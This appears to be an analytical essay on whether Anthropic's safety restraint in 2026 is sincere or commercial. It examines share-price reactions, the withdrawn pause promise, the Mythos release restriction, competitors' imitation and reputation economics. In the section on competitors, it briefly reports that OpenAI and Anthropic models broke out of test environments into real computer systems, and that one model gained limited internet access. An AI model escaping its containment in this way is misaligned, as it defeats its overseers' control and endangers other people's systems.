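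Anthropic shares opened at $96.63, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). That was $4.75 above the previous close, so about two thirds of the day's gain came after trading began. Professional investors usually react to a public announcement within minutes. Some may have taken longer to read a 4,000-word essay, but the slow climb looks more like growing enthusiasm for the shares than a judgment about the delay.

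### The September fall

Investors had reacted very differently eleven weeks earlier. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) cites a CNBC report that investors feared the effects of an industry-wide slowdown. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10%, the memory-chip maker Micron fell about 7%, and Nvidia fell more than 3%.

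Anthropic was not yet listed, so nobody can compare its share price on the two dates, but chip companies reacted in opposite ways. On 30 November, Micron rose more than 6% and Nvidia 1.4%, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*.

The difference makes sense. If Anthropic alone delays a training run, its competitors can keep buying chips and may even buy more to take advantage of the delay. If every AI company slows down, they will probably all buy fewer chips, and suppliers will have nobody else to sell them to.

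For an AI company, however, a shared limit can be much cheaper than holding back alone. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic $10 billion, of which $8 billion is business that goes to competitors. If the competitors have to wait too, the cost falls to about $2 billion. Anthropic's support for an industry-wide slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of its sincerity than a delay it imposes on itself. The lower cost of a shared limit also makes it harder to interpret the reaction to the November essay, in which Amodei asked for laws to slow everyone down, because investors might have thought such laws would protect Anthropic from being overtaken. But investors who took the proposal seriously should also have sold chip shares, as they did in September, and instead they were buying them.

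### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's share price may have reflected some of the cost of restraint from the beginning. The first page of its prospectus describes the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose, without promising that either will come first. The trust and the founders control the company through shares that carry no right to profits. Other investors would have little power to stop a costly delay, and could have offered less for their shares because of that risk.

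How much less they offered is unknown, partly because the prospectus didn't make such sacrifices sound very likely. Mowshowitz thought it understated the company's willingness to make them, and that it also played down the danger of AI to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. By his account, it also presents using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

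In September Amodei had written that the company tried to put "prudence over profit". A buyer who had read only the prospectus would have had less reason to expect that. Mowshowitz also took what Amodei wrote to mean that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. If investors read it the same way, the November delay should have surprised them, and displeased them if they thought it was expensive.

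### Why the shares may have risen

Investors may have thought that the delay would cost Anthropic little. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and it could keep selling and improving its existing models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. In that case k would be close to zero, and the announcement could be safety-washing. Another commenter replied that a staff member would probably expose such a public deception. A low expected cost would explain why the shares didn't fall, but not why they rose by 15.9%.

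They could have risen because the essay reassured customers or regulators. The evidence on what enterprise customers care about gives little reason to expect a large effect on sales. Regulation is a more promising explanation, since Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI and a coming change in the balance of power in Washington. If Anthropic's caution made it 5 percentage points less likely to face a rule that would cut its value by 20%, that would be worth 1% of the company, or about $12 billion. This would easily cover a $1.2 billion delay but explain only a small part of the rise.

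Investors could also have seen the delay as a sign of strength. A company that waits six weeks may be confident that it is ahead, and one that wants stronger security for its next model may expect that model to be unusually capable. They could have bought the shares because of what they inferred about Claude, even if they thought restraint itself lost money.

Most of the rise probably had other causes. The shares were already recovering when the essay came out, having touched $73.85 the week before, well below the offering price of $83 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). Few shares were available to trade, as well. Reports of the amount raised in the offering range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion, or roughly 7% to 11% of the company at $83 a share. With so few shares available, a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can push up the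 price. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warns that the price may not hold once insiders are free to sell more.

A somewhat better test may come in January if Anthropic announces another pretraining delay then. By that time its shares will have traded for more than a month, and investors will have had time to work out what the first delay cost.

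## Whether an insincere company would do the same

Anthropic's share price can't yet show whether restraint is profitable, but its competitors also have money at stake. If restraint earns back its cost, they have a reason to copy it even if they care little about safety. They have copied some of Anthropic's practices and pointedly declined to copy the rest.

### What competitors have copied

Safety frameworks spread first. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the RSP's publication in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now followed Anthropic.

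In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes in software that Anthropic at first let only about forty companies use it. Later that month TIME reported that leading AI companies were increasingly limiting access to their best models. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind among the examples. OpenAI later slowed the release of its Astra model, citing the model's hacking abilities.

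OpenAI has also interrupted its own training. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet.

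Copying would support the critics if companies did it because restraint pays, but they could have had other reasons, such as regulation. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) suggests that companies under similar political pressure may have developed similar frameworks in parallel. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such a framework. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. OpenAI and DeepMind published theirs before any of those laws, though they may have hoped to influence the legislation. A framework is also cheap to publish, so even a purely commercial company needs only a small reward to write one.

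Companies that build similar models run into similar dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The Associated Press reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Neither needed the other's example to do this, because no company wants its model to attack other people's computers. OpenAI's training pauses also came before the training delay that Anthropic announced in November, so OpenAI can't have been copying that delay.

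Restricted releases are older than Anthropic. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released the model in stages. Tech Trenches points out that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, publicly argued for the staged release, and that Dario Amodei had led the research team that built the model. Both later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore have been returning to its own earlier practice in 2026.

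Real concern could also explain some of the copying, but competitors' public statements are poor evidence of that concern. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown in September, but doing so committed them to nothing. It was probably also good publicity, since *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days around their statements. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

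The decisions that competitors have declined to copy are more revealing. Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data, while OpenAI offered not to keep any. OpenAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. If either of Anthropic's decisions had looked profitable for any AI company, OpenAI would have had a reason to do the same.

OpenAI's choices don't quite prove that Anthropic expected to lose money. If one of a town's two cafés bans laptops, the ban might attract enough people who want quiet to pay for itself, while the other café profits from customers with laptops. Similarly, OpenAI's choices show that restraint didn't look profitable for a second company, which could gain by serving the customers that Anthropic turned away. They are still some of the better evidence that Anthropic's more expensive decisions weren't simply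 good business.

### When copying is the aim

Anthropic has always wanted competitors to copy it, a strategy Amodei calls the "race to the top". If one company shows that it can build AI carefully and still succeed, customers, staff and governments will expect the same from the others, which then have to compete on safety.

Imitation can benefit the public far more than the original act. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If one company halves its own risk, the chance falls only to 8.7%, but if all five do so, it falls to 4.9%. This is pooling, in which sincere and insincere companies act alike, so it hides their motives, but somebody who mainly wants fewer accidents should be happy to accept that.

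The strategy also gives a sincere company a reason to publicise its restraint, since competitors can't copy something they haven't heard about. Critics who treat Anthropic's publicity as a sign of safety-washing should allow for this. But publicity carries some risk, because staff may resent a good cause if they think their employer is exploiting it.

A more serious problem is that competitors may copy only what people can see. A company can publish a safety framework as long as Anthropic's and assign only two people to carry it out. If customers and regulators can't tell the difference, every company will have a framework and the chance of an accident may hardly change. Dubach suggests comparing how fast AI capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. As of May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster.

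Amodei also uses the race to the top to justify competing hard. In October 2026 he wrote that such strategies work much better "if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine actions by Anthropic that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips, and letting Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei treats these as ordinary business in his reply, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints.

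A company that sincerely believed in the race to the top would buy the chips, and so would one that only wanted to win. The purchases are therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any amount of racing, and Anthropic hasn't said at what point the danger it adds would outweigh the good example it sets.

### Reputation as a bond

Customers may not need to know a company's motives if it would lose enough money by misbehaving. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, describes a seller that cares only about profit and buyers who can't judge quality until after they have paid. The seller could make a quick gain by delivering something worse than it promised. But if buyers pay a premium for quality and stop buying once they have been cheated, cheating loses the seller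 all its future premiums.

Klein and Leffler assumed that cheated buyers always find out. If they find out only some of the time, a self-interested company keeps its word as long as:

chance of detection × yearly premium ÷ discount rate ≥ gain from breaking its word

A company's discount rate measures how much less it values money that arrives a year later. Suppose an AI company's reputation for keeping its safety promises earns it an extra $2 billion a year, and the company's discount rate is 10%. That income is worth $20 billion today, because $20 billion invested at 10% would pay $2 billion a year. If outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering a broken promise, the company expects to lose $10 billion by breaking one, so it won't break one for a smaller gain.

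Anthropic's actual bond may be much smaller. If 2% of its sales depended on its safety reputation, as in the earlier example, the premium at early 2026 sales would be about $260 million a year after computing costs. With the same discount rate and chance of detection, that would deter Anthropic only from gains of up to $1.3 billion. Adding the hypothetical payroll savings of $500 million a year would raise the figure to $3.8 billion.

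The table shows how quickly the bond weakens when outsiders can't see what a company does, or when the company doesn't expect the premium to last.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Value today of future premiums | Largest gain the company resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Outsiders rarely see the conduct | 2% | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| The premium will last only two more years | 50% | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion |

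Much of what matters for safety is hard for outsiders to see. They can check whether Anthropic published a risk report, but not whether a manager pressed the staff who wrote it to sound more confident, or how much computing power safety researchers asked for and didn't get. Audits and whistleblower protections make such problems more likely to be detected.

Some gains from breaking a promise would also be too large for the bond to deter. If breaking one raised the value of a $1.2 trillion company by 5%, its shareholders would gain $60 billion, six times what the bond could deter in the starting example. AI companies expect gains of roughly this size from being first to automate their own research. A company that expects such a gain in two years also has little reason to worry about its reputation in ten.

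A catastrophe could end the market, leaving no customers to punish the company responsible. A self-interested company would still want to avoid destroying itself. For shareholders in a $1.2 trillion company, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $12 billion, but that figure excludes the harm to everyone else. The company also has less reason to hold back if it thinks a competitor will probably cause the same catastrophe anyway.

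A company with a reputation to protect is most likely to keep a promise that outsiders can easily check and customers care about. An insincere company would keep that kind of promise too, so customers can safely rely on it but learn very little about the company's motives from seeing it kept.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but moved some of the more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and promised a risk report every three to six months.

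Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
- Its tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out calling them safe but did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that newer models are available before they finish.
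- Some of the protection it might eventually need was out of reach. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that defending a model against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The promise depended largely on Anthropic's own measurements, so outsiders would have had a fairly low chance of detecting a violation.

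The promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, while the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic still gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding, and failed to correct people who thought so.

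Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the revision as an announcement that Anthropic was "open for business". Tech Trenches notes that investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but says these dates don't prove a motive. The essay describes Anthropic's reasoning as sound and calls that more worrying, because it means even an honest company may drop a promise once keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

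Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought it was better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. But they also point out that the public lost something, since releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have caused a scandal, while a risk report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway probably won't.

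There is no clear sign that customers or investors punished Anthropic. Its share of businesses on Ramp rose by ten percentage points between February and April, and by the end of May investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic announced the change itself, so nobody had to discover it. If a large premium had depended on the promise, some of it should have disappeared. The Tech Trenches author had recommended Anthropic to others partly because of the promise and felt let down, but he doesn't report taking his business elsewhere.

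The timing weakens this evidence. Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the day version 3.0 took effect. Within a week, people who admired the company for standing up to the Pentagon may have outnumbered customers who disliked the revision. Still, a loss of several billion dollars a year would probably have been visible, so Anthropic was not earning anything close to that from the promise.

A purely commercial company would withdraw a promise that earned it little and might become very expensive, and would do so before it had to either keep or break it. A sincere company that believed a lone pause would make the world less safe might withdraw it too. If 90% of insincere companies and 60% of sincere ones would have revised the policy (both figures are guesses), an observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic was sincere should now be 40% confident, a moderate fall.

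The revision does more damage to Anthropic's ability to bind itself. Anthropic records that it had amended the policy three more times by the end of May, and it did so again in July. Some of these changes are sensible maintenance, and Anthropic's decision to delay a training run in November shows that it can still hold back without having promised to. But a customer or government that wants a guarantee now has to rely mostly on Anthropic's judgment at the time.

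### The break with the safety community

Many of Anthropic's early supporters worked on AI safety, and some of them publicly turned against the company in autumn 2026. The first shock was Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. The Associated Press reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. Safety advocates thought this threshold was far too high. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress,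 and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but that it would override so many state laws that passing nothing might be just as good. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that lawmakers had asked what the company's existing proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company's opening draft shows what it is willing to settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

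This was the immediate background to Calvin's list. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and answered with his own list of decisions from the past year that he said had been good for safety and very costly for the company, such as supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, not always public, compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

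On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to create a race to the top.

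Much of this criticism is about strategy. Someone can believe that Amodei is entirely sincere and still think he is likely to cause a disaster because his company is so good at building AI. Adler's remark doesn't require any view about motives. The complaint about the bill is more relevant to motives, because a company that privately asks for weaker rules than its public warnings imply may be putting its own interests first.

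Safety advocates buy very little AI, so losing their approval probably has little effect on Anthropic's sales, though it could make the most safety-minded researchers harder to recruit. If these advocates no longer give Anthropic credit for restraint, the company can expect to benefit less from showing it, so any restraint it does show will be slightly better evidence of sincerity than before.

### Mythos and advertising

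Amodei cites the Mythos restriction as one of his main examples of a costly decision. Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February 2026, but gave access to only a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hackers. It opened the class to the public in June, after finishing the safeguards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of Amodei's post, judges that the four-month wait probably used up a good part of Anthropic's lead.

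Anthropic earned about $11 billion in revenue from February to May. If an immediate public release of Mythos would have added 10%, the company gave up around $1.1 billion in sales, or roughly $430 million after computing costs. The 10% is a guess, and the true cost could have been much lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power that spring and selling Mythos widely would have meant selling less of something else.

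The restriction also brought benefits that an insincere company would have wanted. Calling a model too dangerous to release is a striking advertisement for its abilities, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If criminals had used Mythos to attack banks and hospitals, many of the victims would have been Anthropic's own customers, and some would have sued. Similar restrictions elsewhere suggest that a company doesn't need to be unusually sincere to hold back a model like this.

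Even so, four months is a long time in this industry, and a company interested only in money could probably have released the model sooner with weaker safeguards. The restriction is moderate evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of competence, because an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it.

The promise to keep Claude free of advertising is much easier to explain commercially. Anthropic made it in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), shortly after OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and then promoted it with Super Bowl commercials. The promise has a plausible principle behind it, that users shouldn't have to wonder whether an advertiser influenced an answer. But Anthropic's customers were mostly businesses, so it had little advertising revenue to lose. If 50 million people used Claude for free and advertisers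 would pay $5 a year for each of them, the promise would cost $250 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

Anyone can see whether Claude carries advertisements, and users prefer it without them. Anthropic will therefore probably keep its promise not to run them for as long as they would earn it little, whatever its leaders value. It left open the possibility of changing its mind, and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

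### Decisions that still reveal something

A decision is better evidence of sincerity if managers expected it to be expensive. It is also better evidence if customers and recruits were unlikely to hear about it or wouldn't have cared, because the company could then expect less in return. Even a cheap decision can therefore be informative if nobody was going to reward it.

The table sorts eight of Anthropic's decisions by these tests, from the strongest evidence of sincerity to the weakest. The ratings are rough judgments.

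| Decision | Expected cost | Could buyers see it at the time? | Did buyers or recruits value it? | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's final terms, February 2026 | Possibly billions of dollars | Yes | Some did | Strong |
| Requiring data retention, June 2026 | Substantial, by Anthropic's own account | Yes | Many buyers disliked it | Fairly strong, but weaker after the September exception |
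| Delaying the first Claude, 2022 | Large for a small company | Hardly | Some safety-minded investors and recruits did | Fairly strong, but only about 2022 |
| Banning Chinese-owned customers, September 2025 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes | Little sign of it | Moderate, because of its other motives |
| Restricting Mythos, February to June 2026 | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | From April | Some did | Moderate |
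| Delaying a training run, November 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Too early to tell | Weak to moderate |
| Filtering biological requests, since May 2025 | Affordable | Partly | Few buyers did, and some laboratories disliked it | Weak to moderate |
| Promising no advertising, February 2026 | Small | Yes | Yes | Weak |

Several decisions near the top were quite visible, so their strength as evidence comes mostly from their expected cost. By contrast, few customers would choose Claude because its biological filters block help with pathogens, but the filters are affordable, other companies use similar ones, and any AI company would fear being blamed for an epidemic.

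When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. In Dubach's view, Amodei could not have given up more to signal his credibility. But an ambitious founder with no interest in safety might well have refused too, because OpenAI was in chaos and accepting would have meant giving up the independence of a company he already ran.

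Anthropic's private conduct ought to be the best evidence, since the company could expect little reward for it. Outsiders usually learn about such conduct from courts, leaks or former employees, and two recent examples support opposite conclusions. Court records show that Anthropic was already holding to its limits on military use in talks with the Pentagon in autumn 2025, months before the dispute became public and could win it admirers. The leaked bill shows that in 2026 it was privately offering lawmakers a draft that many safety advocates considered weaker than its public warnings warranted.
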